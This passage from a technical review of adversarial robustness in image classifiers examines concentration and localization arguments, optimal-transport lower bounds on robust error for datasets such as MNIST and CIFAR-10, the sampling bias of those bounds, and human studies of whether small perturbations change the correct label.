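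They also suggest that ambiguous images may explain the vulnerability of robust networks more fundamentally than concentration does, but their own abstention experiment is evidence against this. They let a network with 59.5 percent robust accuracy abstain on the 2 percent most ambiguous images, and its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4 percent. The network had failed on most of the ambiguous images, but these accounted for only about 1.7 of its 40.5 percentage points of robust error.

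The method also needs many human judgments per image, which few datasets have. Zhang and Evans tried to replace these judgments with an algorithm that detects labelling errors from a network's predictions, but the images it flagged were a poor match for the ones humans were uncertain about.

### How much of the cube an image class fills

All these estimates use images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, although the theorems are about what happens as dimension grows. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied three image datasets, each at several resolutions: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and 17,411 synthetic images that a classifier has to attribute to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB).

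They first measured localization, which Pal and colleagues had shown to be necessary for a robust classifier. For each class they compute the principal components, find the range of the images along each one, and multiply the $n$ ranges to get the volume of a box that contains every image. The measure is

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}.$$

The typical side of the box has length $e^{-\lambda}$, compared with 1 for the full cube. In the seed photographs, the average λ of a class rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05.

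| Dataset | Average class, 32 pixels | Average class, 96 pixels | Whole dataset, 32 pixels | Whole dataset, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

The hypercube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful guarantee for localized classes. A class confined to the box has a peak density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the bound is informative only if the adversary can change the pixel values by a root-mean-square amount of about $\sqrt{\lambda/\pi}$. For λ = 0.80 that is 0.50, enough to turn any picture flat grey. For λ = 2.91 it is 0.96, almost the difference between an all-black and an all-white picture. The attacks in the study typically changed pixels by 0.001 to 0.01.

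Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues go further and say that localization violates the assumptions of concentration-based theorems in general. That is true of the hypercube theorem but not of the others. For example, data spread evenly over a small cube with sides of 0.2 has a λ of 1.61, well within the measured range. Yet it is more tightly concentrated than data spread over the full cube, because a budget of 0.2 achieves what takes a budget of 1 on the full cube. A classifier that errs on 1 percent of such data would be extremely easy to attack, so we cannot infer $h$ from λ.

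Much of the rise in λ also occurs because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, so the additional principal components have very small ranges. If enlargement only duplicates pixels, the box has no volume and λ is infinite, although the classes are no easier or harder to separate. The table fits this explanation, because most of the localization is common to the whole dataset. At 96 pixels, restricting to one class increases λ by only 0.24 to 0.60.

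### Augmentation and the box

A colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 coordinates. If there are fewer images than coordinates, the box is flat in some direction and its volume is zero. The datasets have a few hundred to a few thousand images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. For the seeds, they made 100 altered versions of each of 300 photographs. They present this as a numerical device and do not claim that it reproduces the true distribution. But the width of the box along its thinnest directions probably depends mostly on the choice of filters and compression settings.

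Having barely more images than dimensions also biases λ upward, because principal components fitted to a sample understate the variance in the directions where it is smallest. For 30,000 independent Gaussian images, this alone would raise λ by about 0.03 at 32 pixels and 0.39 at 96, which is a noticeable part of the measured rise but far from all of it. The augmented images aren't independent, so the real bias may be larger.

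The box also may not contain most of the class, although it contains the whole sample. Even along directions chosen in advance, a new image would fall outside the range of 30,000 earlier ones in about 1.8 of the 27,648 directions on average. Slightly longer sides would fix this and would hardly change λ. In the other direction, the box overstates the volume the images need because it has many empty corners. I expect the finding of strong localization to hold up, but the exact values and their growth rate are much less certain.

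### Attacks still got easier

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher-resolution networks were easier to fool, the opposite of what we would expect if localization made robustness easier to achieve in practice. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four defence settings (one of them no defence), four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels, and the three datasets. They attacked each network with gradient steps and recorded how much distortion was enough to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly.

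The table shows the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The pixel change is a root mean square on the 0 to 255 scale, and the L2 length follows from it.

| Dataset | Pixel change, 64 pixels | Pixel change, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

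The change per pixel needed for a successful attack fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, it was smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for every combination of architecture and defence. Whether attacks became easier depends on the measure, because the total L2 norm of the perturbation grew in all three datasets. Against a fixed L2 budget, the best 400-pixel networks were more robust than the best 64-pixel ones. However, the L2 norm of the images also increases with the number of pixels, and it grew much faster than that of the perturbations.

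Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, followed the same pattern. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a version of the hypercube theorem for these attacks. If each label occupies a fixed share of the cube, the additional distance needed to reach a chosen label stays bounded as dimension grows. Localization makes this theorem as uninformative as the original. In the experiments on the seed photographs, the mean squared distortion of a targeted attack was 3.8 times that of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400. On ResynthDB the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9.

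The study leaves open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the decline in robustness. The averaging argument that Shafahi and colleagues applied to enlarged digits rules out geometry as the sole cause. Averaging can't increase the mean squared size of a perturbation, so a 64-pixel network given block averages of a 256-pixel picture withstands at least as large a change per pixel as it does on 64-pixel pictures. For the seed photographs that change is 6.6 levels, while the best network trained directly on 256-pixel pictures withstood only 2.2. The best achievable robustness per pixel therefore can't fall as resolution rises, apart from small differences between averaging and the interpolation used in the study.

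The networks trained on averaged, low-resolution images were usually less accurate on clean images. The high-resolution networks may have gained accuracy from fine detail that an adversary can easily change. That would also explain why the decline was steepest on ResynthDB, where the task is to recognize the faint traces that different generators leave. A shortage of data could also contribute, since the number of coordinates rose 39-fold while the number of training pictures stayed the same. The adversarial training was also fairly weak. It stopped altering each picture as soon as the network misclassified it, so the networks rarely trained on perturbations larger than the minimum needed to cause an error.

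### What would settle the question

For small images, the half-space results show that concentration of the inputs does not make the robust errors of trained networks unavoidable. It is still unknown whether concentration makes robust errors unavoidable for the kinds of mistakes that accurate classifiers make, and at realistic resolutions.

Answering that would require a dataset of large photographs with many human judgments for each, so that a search could be limited to plausible error sets. The requirement should apply to each part of the error set, because a requirement on the average is easy to satisfy. The photographs would have to be independent, with no augmented copies, and some would have to be kept out of the search. For a set that expands to 6 percent of the data, 10,000 held-out photographs give a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus half a percentage point. Running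 the search on the same photographs at several resolutions would show whether $h$ rises with dimension.

Such a study could show that concentration does not rule out robust classifiers of large images. Failing to find a slowly expanding set would be inconclusive, because a better family of sets might contain one. Proving that no such set exists would require an assumption about how photographs are distributed and a way to test that assumption on real photographs.

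## How large is the transport bound on real datasets, and what does a finite sample show?

Software can compute the transport bound exactly for a given set of images, without the search over error sets that makes concentration hard to measure. At the perturbation budgets researchers normally use, the bound has almost always been zero, while trained networks still misclassify a large share of attacked images. But the computation also gives zero for some kinds of data on which no robust classifier exists.

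### Threes against sevens

Bhagoji and colleagues ran the first such computation in 2019. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in three datasets. These classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained networks adversarially and attacked them on the same data with at least ten gradient steps. On clean images, the networks were 99.9 percent accurate for MNIST and Fashion MNIST and 97 percent accurate for CIFAR-10.

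Adversarial training converged only up to L2 budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Within those limits, the networks' robust error was above the transport lower bound, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack could only have widened the gap.

Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that at those budgets too many perturbed images lie close to the boundary. The MNIST data may be part of the reason. Dai and colleagues (2023) found that a seven is on average 5.5 away from the nearest digit of another class, and at a budget of 3.8 two images conflict if they are up to 7.6 apart. On CIFAR-10, they found a floor of zero for all ten classes of the training set at a budget of 2, and the floor can't be higher for a subset of those images or a smaller budget. Some classifier is therefore right on all 4,000 cats and horses under attack at 1.5, so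 the data can't explain why training failed to find it.

The lower bound was zero for almost all L-infinity budgets. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST it jumped to one half at a budget of 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero up to 0.2, while the defences of the time had worked only for budgets up to 0.1. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that the classes are very well separated in this distance and that good classifiers exist.

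### Cats against dogs, with and without noise

Pydi and Jog used classes 3 and 5 of the same datasets and of SVHN, with 5,000 images per class. For CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and dogs, the lower bound was zero at L-infinity budgets up to 40/255, five times the usual 8/255, and at an L2 budget of 3.

They doubted that these zeros describe the true distributions, since nobody expects a perfect classifier to exist against a very strong adversary. So they replaced each image with a Gaussian centred on it. To compute a lower bound for the two resulting mixtures, they matched the images of the two classes one to one and applied the exact solution for two Gaussians to each pair. This raised the lower bound on error for cats and dogs at an L2 budget of 3 from zero to 25 percent.

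That figure depends on an enormous amount of noise. For two images a distance $D$ apart, each blurred with standard deviation σ, the lowest robust error is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{D/2-\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

Pydi and Jog set σ to half the average distance between images of the two classes. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated images are roughly 20 apart and σ is about 10. The formula gives an error of 24 percent at ε = 3, close to the published value. But pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation ten times the full range of a pixel, and it produces an error of 16 percent even with no adversary. With σ = 0.25, the same calculation gives almost zero.

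This bound applies to classifiers *tested* on noisy images, so it doesn't support Pydi and Jog's further claim that no algorithm trained with this kind of noise can have a robust error below 25 percent on CIFAR-10. A classifier trained with noise but tested on images without added noise is subject to the original lower bound, which is zero for CIFAR-10.

### Three classes and ten

With more classes, the gap between the error that training achieves and the lower bound is even larger. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a large network on 1,000 images each of airplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, then attacked it with a strong gradient method from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. At a budget where the lower bound was near zero, they could not get the robust error much below 60 percent, compared with 67 percent for guessing among three classes. Larger networks helped only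 at an L2 budget of 1, the smallest they tried, and standard adversarial training did worse than TRADES.

Dai and colleagues interpret this as a failure to fit the training data, so a shortage of examples can't explain it. Either the networks can't represent a robust classifier for these images, or the optimization doesn't reach one.

The ten-class results use the full training sets. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class roughly indicates where conflicts begin. On CIFAR-10 it ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, and on MNIST from 4.3 for ones to 7.1 for zeros. A deer at the average distance has no conflicts until the L2 budget reaches 4.1, half that distance. A few pairs of classes account for most of the conflicts. On MNIST at a budget of 3, fours and sevens both conflict heavily with nines. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, birds and deer conflict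 the most, and frogs also conflict with both.

The upper bound on the best deterministic classifier's error rises sharply once the perturbation budget exceeds about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so that error is known only loosely at larger budgets.

García Trillos and colleagues used much smaller samples in 2024, which let them check their shortcuts against the exact answer. For four classes of 50 images each, counting only conflicts between pairs gave the exact floor in almost every case where the floor was below 30 percent. They regard a floor of 20 percent as a sign that the budget is too large to train with. That seems sensible, since optimization cannot remove a positive floor on the training images.

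García Trillos and García Trillos computed lower bounds on cross-entropy for handwritten digits in October 2025. For L-infinity distance, the bound rose in steps as the allowed perturbation grew, because the distances between digits cluster around a few values. If the lower bound on error is zero, the bound on cross-entropy is also zero, because when no images conflict, a classifier can give the correct label probability 1 throughout each image's neighbourhood.

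### The gap at standard budgets

At the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images conflict only if no pixel value differs by more than 0.063. Yang and colleagues found that the closest training images of different classes were 0.212 apart, so the lower bound on adversarial error for the training set is zero. The table compares this and other lower bounds with the errors of trained networks.

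| Dataset and budget | Floor on the training images | Error of a leading network | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 1.52 | 0 | 27% | certified |
| MNIST, L2 2.0 | 0 | 44% | certified |
| CIFAR-10, L2 1.0 | 0 | 60% | certified |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.0 | 0 | 80% | certified |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 0 | 29% | under AutoAttack |

The certified errors, which are upper bounds on the networks' robust errors, are the best that Dai and colleagues found on a leaderboard in 2023. The last row comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who in March 2026 studied networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The highest robust accuracy they report is 71.07 percent, for a network published in 2023. Newer networks may have done better, but any network with robust accuracy below 100 percent has a robust error above the lower bound of zero.

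The gap has different causes at different budgets. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Yang and colleagues' network was robust on most of its training images, and its main problem was poor generalization. An L2 adversary with a budget of 2 is strictly stronger than that L-infinity adversary, because an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74. At the larger L2 budgets that Bhagoji and colleagues and Dai and colleagues tried, training fails even on the training images.

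### Why a sample's floor is too low on average

People usually want to know the optimal robust error for the whole population that the images came from, and the computed lower bound underestimates it on average.

Suppose the $n$ images are independent draws from the population. Let $\hat R_\varepsilon(f)$ be the share of them on which the adversary can fool $f$. The computed floor, $\hat R_\varepsilon^*$, is the lowest such share over all classifiers.

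1. For a classifier $f$ chosen in advance, the average of $\hat R_\varepsilon(f)$ over many samples is $R_\varepsilon(f)$.
2. On every sample, $\hat R_\varepsilon^*\le\hat R_\varepsilon(f)$, because $f$ is one of the classifiers in the minimum.
3. The average floor is therefore at most $R_\varepsilon(f)$. This holds for every $f$, including those as close to optimal as one likes.

Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_\varepsilon^*\big]\le R_\varepsilon^*.$$

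The bias arises because the classifier that attains the computed lower bound can be chosen using the sample and its labels. It can have a separate region around every image and doesn't have to generalize to new ones.

The bias shrinks as the sample grows. Removing each image in turn from a sample of $n+1$ images gives $n+1$ samples of $n$ images. The best classifier for the full sample has the same average error over these smaller samples as it has on the full sample, but each smaller sample may have a better classifier of its own. The average floor for $n$ images is therefore at most the average floor for $n+1$. For the same dataset and budget, a floor from 100 images per class will tend to lie below one from 5,000.

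The bias can be very large. Suppose there are a million possible pictures, all far apart, and both classes produce each one equally often. The labels are then pure chance, and the optimal robust error is 50 percent. In a sample, a conflict appears only when the same picture occurs in both classes.

| Images per class | Average computed floor | True optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.25% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 4.5% | 50% |
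| 1,000,000 | 24% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 41% | 50% |

### Noise with coin-toss labels

If the two classes have the same continuous distribution, a sample never contains the same picture twice. For example, if 32-by-32 colour pictures have independent random pixel values between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides each label, every classifier is wrong half of the time, with or without an adversary.

Drawing 5,000 pictures per class, as Pydi and Jog did, gives 25 million pairs from different classes. It is practically certain that the two pictures in every pair are more than 20 apart in L2 distance and more than 0.9 apart in L-infinity distance. No pair then conflicts at any L2 budget below 10 or any L-infinity budget below 0.45, so the computed floor is zero. At the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255, we would need more than $10^{1400}$ pictures per class to expect a single conflict.

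By this measure, coin-toss noise looks better separated than CIFAR-10, where the L-infinity lower bound becomes positive soon after 0.2. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded from their lower bounds of zero that good classifiers exist. That conclusion therefore holds for the 4,000 images they used but doesn't follow for other images of cats and horses. The distances Yang and colleagues measured have the same weakness.

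Held-out test images give better evidence. A network that classifies 71 percent of attacked test images correctly has learned something it could not have learned from random labels. Its score also gives an upper bound on the optimal robust error for the population, since the best classifier does at least as well. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that error is at most about 29 percent, if AutoAttack missed few successful perturbations. The computed lower bound is zero.

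### What a positive floor proves

A positive floor is much more informative. Let $f^*$ be an optimal classifier for the population. Its error on the sample is an ordinary average of $n$ independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, and the computed floor can't exceed that average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages,

$$P\big(\hat R_\varepsilon^*\ge R_\varepsilon^*+t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

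With 95 percent confidence, the optimal robust error is therefore at least

$$\hat R_\varepsilon^*-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The amount subtracted from the sample's floor is 8.7 percentage points for 200 images, 1.9 for 4,000 and 0.5 for 50,000. If the 4,000 images used by Bhagoji and colleagues give a floor of 10 percent at some budget, the optimal error over all such images is at least 8.1 percent. The formula doesn't include the dimension, and it requires only that the images are independent and the budget is fixed beforehand.

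A sample can therefore prove that some error is unavoidable, which it couldn't do for concentration.

### What the limit theorems add

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variation between samples. The central limit theorems that Kim and Kwon proved in September 2026 describe the actual variation, for a somewhat different adversary. Because a hard budget can make the optimum jump, they use a smooth penalty such as

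$$c(x,x')=\left(\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\varepsilon}\right)^p,\qquad p>1.$$

The adversary may move an input any distance, but this penalty is subtracted from the error it causes. As $p$ grows, the penalty approaches a hard limit of ε on the distance.

The penalized optimum is also a valid lower bound for the hard budget. Moving an input gains the adversary at most 1, and every move longer than ε carries a penalty greater than 1, so an optimal adversary never moves an input farther than ε. It therefore stays within the hard budget, and subtracting the penalty can only lower the result.

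Let $\hat R$ be the penalized optimum for a sample of $n$ inputs. The first theorem is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat R-\mathbb{E}[\hat R]\big)\;\to\;N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}[g(X,Y)]\big),$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the probability of a correct answer that the optimal classifier guarantees for an input, counting the adversary's payment in the classifier's favour. It plays the part of $q_v$ in the linear program for finite data. If $g$ is ½ for a tenth of the inputs and 1 for the rest, its standard deviation is 0.15. With 10,000 images the standard error of the floor is then 0.15 percentage points.

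This gives a confidence interval for $\mathbb{E}[\hat R]$, the average floor for samples of that size. Kim and Kwon call the result only partially satisfactory because of a potential bias relative to the population. The argument about averages given above also works for the penalized problem, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat R]$ is no larger than the population optimum. The lower end of the interval is therefore also an approximate lower limit for the population optimum, usually a tighter one than Hoeffding's. The upper end is not an upper limit for the population optimum.

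The theorem requires $g$ to be fully unique, whereas potentials in ordinary optimal transport are unique only up to a constant added to one side and subtracted from the other. That is not enough here, because the number of images per class is random, so shifting the constant changes the variance. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove full uniqueness if both have densities and connected supports, the optimal attack leaves some inputs unpaired, and the penalty is strictly convex. Two identical, equally common classes don't qualify, because the adversary can pair every input. Strict convexity rules out powers of the L-infinity distance, whose balls have flat faces, and therefore the softened version of the most common adversary in the field.

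Their second theorem removes the bias by adding random noise to every input, in both the sample and the population. The sample optimum is then normally distributed around the population optimum for noisy inputs. The noise must have a very smooth density, with integrable derivatives of order higher than half the dimension, which Gaussian noise satisfies. As with the mixtures of Pydi and Jog, the result applies to noisy images rather than the original ones. The sample optimum is also harder to compute, because the noise turns the sample from a finite set of points into a continuous distribution.

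The theorem is asymptotic, and in high dimensions even a large sample can be far from the limit. Suppose 51 percent of the labels in the random-picture example are class 1, so that the optimal attack leaves some inputs unpaired, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25. The theorem then applies, and the population optimum is 49 percent. A sample close to the limit would give a value within about a percentage point of that. But with 10,000 pictures the sample optimum would be practically zero, because the clouds around the sampled pictures hardly overlap. An interval around that value would be very narrow but about 49 points too low.

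Kim and Kwon also bound how far a classifier that is optimal on the sample can fall short on the population. The shortfall in penalized robust error is at most

$$2\max\{2,L\}\,W_1(\mu,\hat\mu_n),$$

where $W_1$ is the transport distance between the population and the sample, and $L$ limits how steeply $g$ can change. A similar argument bounds the bias of the floor. For the penalty above, $L$ is about $p/\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as the penalty approaches a hard budget. With $p=2$ and an L2 budget of 0.5, the bound is eight times $W_1$. It exceeds 1, and so says nothing, if new images are typically more than an eighth of a unit from the nearest sampled one.

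In $d$ dimensions the average $W_1$ shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving this bound for 32-by-32 colour images takes $2^{3072}$ times as many images. If the data occupy only $k$ dimensions, the rate improves to about $n^{-1/k}$. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class occupy about 20 dimensions. Halving the bound would then take about a million times as many images, or 50 billion for a dataset that now has 50,000.

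## Do norm-bounded perturbations always preserve the correct label?

Robust error compares a classifier's prediction on a perturbed input with the original label, so it makes sense only if the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the term "proximity assumption" for the assumption that a small perturbation almost never changes the true label. How to interpret a positive lower bound on robust error depends on whether this assumption holds at the given perturbation budget.

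### What a floor implies about the budget

Suppose every input $x$, altered or not, has one correct label $c(x)$. The rule $c$ is itself a classifier, so the optimal robust error can't exceed the robust error of $c$:

$$R_\varepsilon^*\le P[\exists\,x'\in N(X): c(x')\ne c(X)].$$

If no allowed perturbation changes the correct label, the right-hand side is zero, so there is no floor. A floor of 20 percent therefore means the adversary can change the correct label of at least 20 percent of inputs, or turn them into something with no correct label, such as a plain grey square. Inputs that were ambiguous before the perturbation can add at most the Bayes error to the floor, which is very small on the usual image benchmarks.

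Suppose objects are between 5 and 15 cm long, with all lengths equally likely, and an object is large if it is at least 10 cm. The adversary can change a length by up to 1 cm, so two objects conflict if they differ by at most 2 cm. The best coupling pairs small objects between 8 and 10 cm with large ones between 10 and 12 cm. These are two fifths of each class, so the transport formula gives a minimum robust error of 20 percent. A cut-off at 10 cm, which labels every object correctly, achieves this minimum. Its robust errors come from objects between 9 and 11 cm, which the adversary can move into the other class. The rule labels the altered object correctly, but this counts as an error because it differs from the original label. A cut-off at 11 cm has the same robust error, although it mislabels every unaltered object between 10 and 11 cm.

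The inequality holds in only one direction, so a floor of zero does not show that the budget preserves the correct label. For example, if the data contain only objects of 5 to 7 cm and 14 to 16 cm, and the budget is 3.4 cm, a cut-off at 10.5 cm has no robust error, because small objects reach at most 10.4 cm and large ones shrink to no less than 10.6 cm. But a small object stretched to 10.2 cm is now large, and the classifier still labels it small. Because of the gap in the data, a classifier can have zero robust error even if its output stays the same past the size at which the correct label changes.

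### Digits that turn into other digits

MNIST has such a gap. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter which digit people see. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, picked the one closest to the original, and moved the original towards it as far as the norm bound allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

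| Change allowed | Method | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | by hand | 88% |
| A few pixels (typically 25), by any amount | program | 55% |

The 40 evaluators probably had little trouble labeling the clean digits, since 98 of the 100 got the same label from everyone who saw them. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported a similar study, also with 40 evaluators.

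A budget of 0.3 is a common choice for MNIST. At that budget the lower bound on robust error is zero for the training images, because Yang and colleagues found that the closest digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget. At 0.4, one network is certified to keep at least 87 percent accuracy on the test set, so the optimal robust error there is at most 13 percent. But a person with an image editor could change the class of 88 percent of the digits at that budget. On 100 digits altered by a program at 0.4, the certified network returned the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people on only 63 percent. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12 percent. The certificate is mathematically correct, but when an alteration changes a digit's class, the original label it guarantees is wrong.

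Robust training made this kind of error more common. On digits that the program altered with a budget of 0.3 and people then relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label a third of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. These figures come from a few dozen images at most, but the trend was consistent and began with networks trained at budgets below 0.1.

To explain how a network can be *too* robust, Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task with two important features. The first equals +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second equals +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in a curated dataset it might match the label 99 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature would then have 99 percent robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99. But with any budget above ½, the adversary can reverse the sign of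 the first feature, and therefore the true label, without changing the classifier's answer. They suggest that MNIST has features like the second one. For instance, the number of bright pixels should be a weak predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one.

### Photographs at the usual budgets

An L2-bounded perturbation can change the correct label of a photograph by replacing a small object, if the bound is large enough. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph using a perturbation of L2 length 19, while random noise of the same length was invisible. If covering an object changes each colour value by about 0.5, a perturbation of length 20 can cover about 530 pixels, or a 23 by 23 patch in a 224 by 224 picture. Researchers commonly train with a bound of 3, which is enough to cover only 12 pixels, so this particular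 problem hardly arises there.

There is direct evidence that perturbations within the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255 can change the correct label of a CIFAR-10 image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network to 73.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, then had three people and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one confident person, gave the original label. They judged the other 727 images, 7 percent of the test set, invalid. In 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had made the image look recognizably like a different animal.

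If people classified all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the performance of many networks of different sizes, and the curves levelled off near 90 percent too. They conclude that perfect robustness to perturbations up to this size is impossible.

Neither number supports that. The raters were all members of the research team, and the network had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before any attack, so some of the pictures were already hard. More importantly, a network can score higher than people when the score depends on the original label. The certified MNIST network returned the original label for 96 percent of the program's altered digits at 0.4, although people had relabelled 37 percent of them. The fitted curves also extrapolate from one family of architectures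 and training methods. The experiment shows that about 28 percent of this network's errors under attack were on pictures in which the raters could not reliably recognize the labelled class. It also lowers the upper limit on the optimal robust error for CIFAR-10 from about 29 to about 26 percent, if AutoAttack missed little.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled his defence with changes of at most 8/255. Choosing from a short list, most people made the same mistakes as the defence, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This evidence is only anecdotal. The note is mainly about a bug in another group's attack. Each of the attack's 20 rounds started from the previous round's output, so the changes reached up to 160/255, large enough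 to notice by looking at the altered pictures.

### Does human vision prove that robustness is possible?

People often cite human vision as proof that a robust classifier exists. Salvatore and colleagues claim that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The second claim is much weaker than the first, and it holds only for some networks.

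Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations of ImageNet photographs on several networks and showed the perturbed images to 119 people. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Those from an adversarially trained network, at an L2 budget of 30, changed about 90 percent of people's answers. When these perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

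A budget of 30 is ten times what that network was trained against, and typically changes each colour value by 20 levels out of 255. It is still small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs, which is about 130, and random noise of length 30 doesn't disrupt people's classifications. Under the same transferred attacks, people withstood perturbations only about twice as large as a second copy of the robust network did.

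Even that comparison may overstate how robust people are. Robust error depends on the worst perturbation for the particular classifier, and nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to find it. Every experiment on people uses perturbations designed for something else, so the results are lower bounds on how easily people can be fooled.

An experiment by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, suggests how much the missing step might matter. They took four robust ImageNet networks and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time on the pictures that targeted it, but 65 to 72 percent of the time on pictures that targeted other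 networks. The first set of figures had to average 50 percent, because the two targeted networks always disagree. Individual networks could still have differed, but none did much better than the rest. People have only ever been tested on pictures that targeted networks, and Reznik and colleagues note that individual observers may have weaknesses of their own that experiments can't easily target.

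Their pictures lie outside any norm ball around a photograph, so the disagreement isn't a failure of robustness in the usual sense. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86 percent of the time, which shows that correct labels exist far from the training data. The disagreement also shows that training inside small balls does little to teach a network those labels.

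Nobody has shown that a person has low robust error at any given perturbation budget. That would require a guarantee about every picture in the ball, like the one a certificate gives for a network. People are robust by definition if the correct label is whatever most people say about the altered picture. If the correct label is the original one, Bartoldson's raters made errors even on pictures that weren't designed to fool them.

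### Neighbourhoods that follow perception

The obvious fix is to replace the norm ball with a set of changes that people regard as irrelevant. The transport theorem allows this because it isn't limited to norm balls, but the inequality at the start of this section also applies to these sets. If a set contains only changes that preserve the label, the floor is zero apart from ambiguous inputs. A positive floor under a perceptual threat model would mostly be a sign that the set included some label-changing edits.

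Such neighbourhoods are hard to specify. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always puts an input closer to every member of its own class than to any member of another. With that distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, so constructing it is as hard as solving the original task. A threat model doesn't need a condition this strong, because a very small norm ball also preserves labels. But the neighbourhood becomes harder to specify as one tries to include *all* the irrelevant changes.

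Researchers who drop the norm bound have to ask people to judge the changed images. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a protocol for doing so, because attacks without a norm bound, such as changes to the content of a scene that viewers overlook, are not guaranteed to be imperceptible. Researchers can also train networks on changes known to be irrelevant to the label. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits as well as adding noise, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

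### A classifier that may abstain

Suppose a classifier may reject an input by answering "don't know", and counts as robust on an input if it labels the unaltered input correctly and never gives a wrong label to a version altered within the budget. Two inputs of different classes then conflict only if the adversary can move one all the way onto the other, because the classifier can reject everything in between. The maximum distance at which they conflict therefore falls from 2ε to ε.

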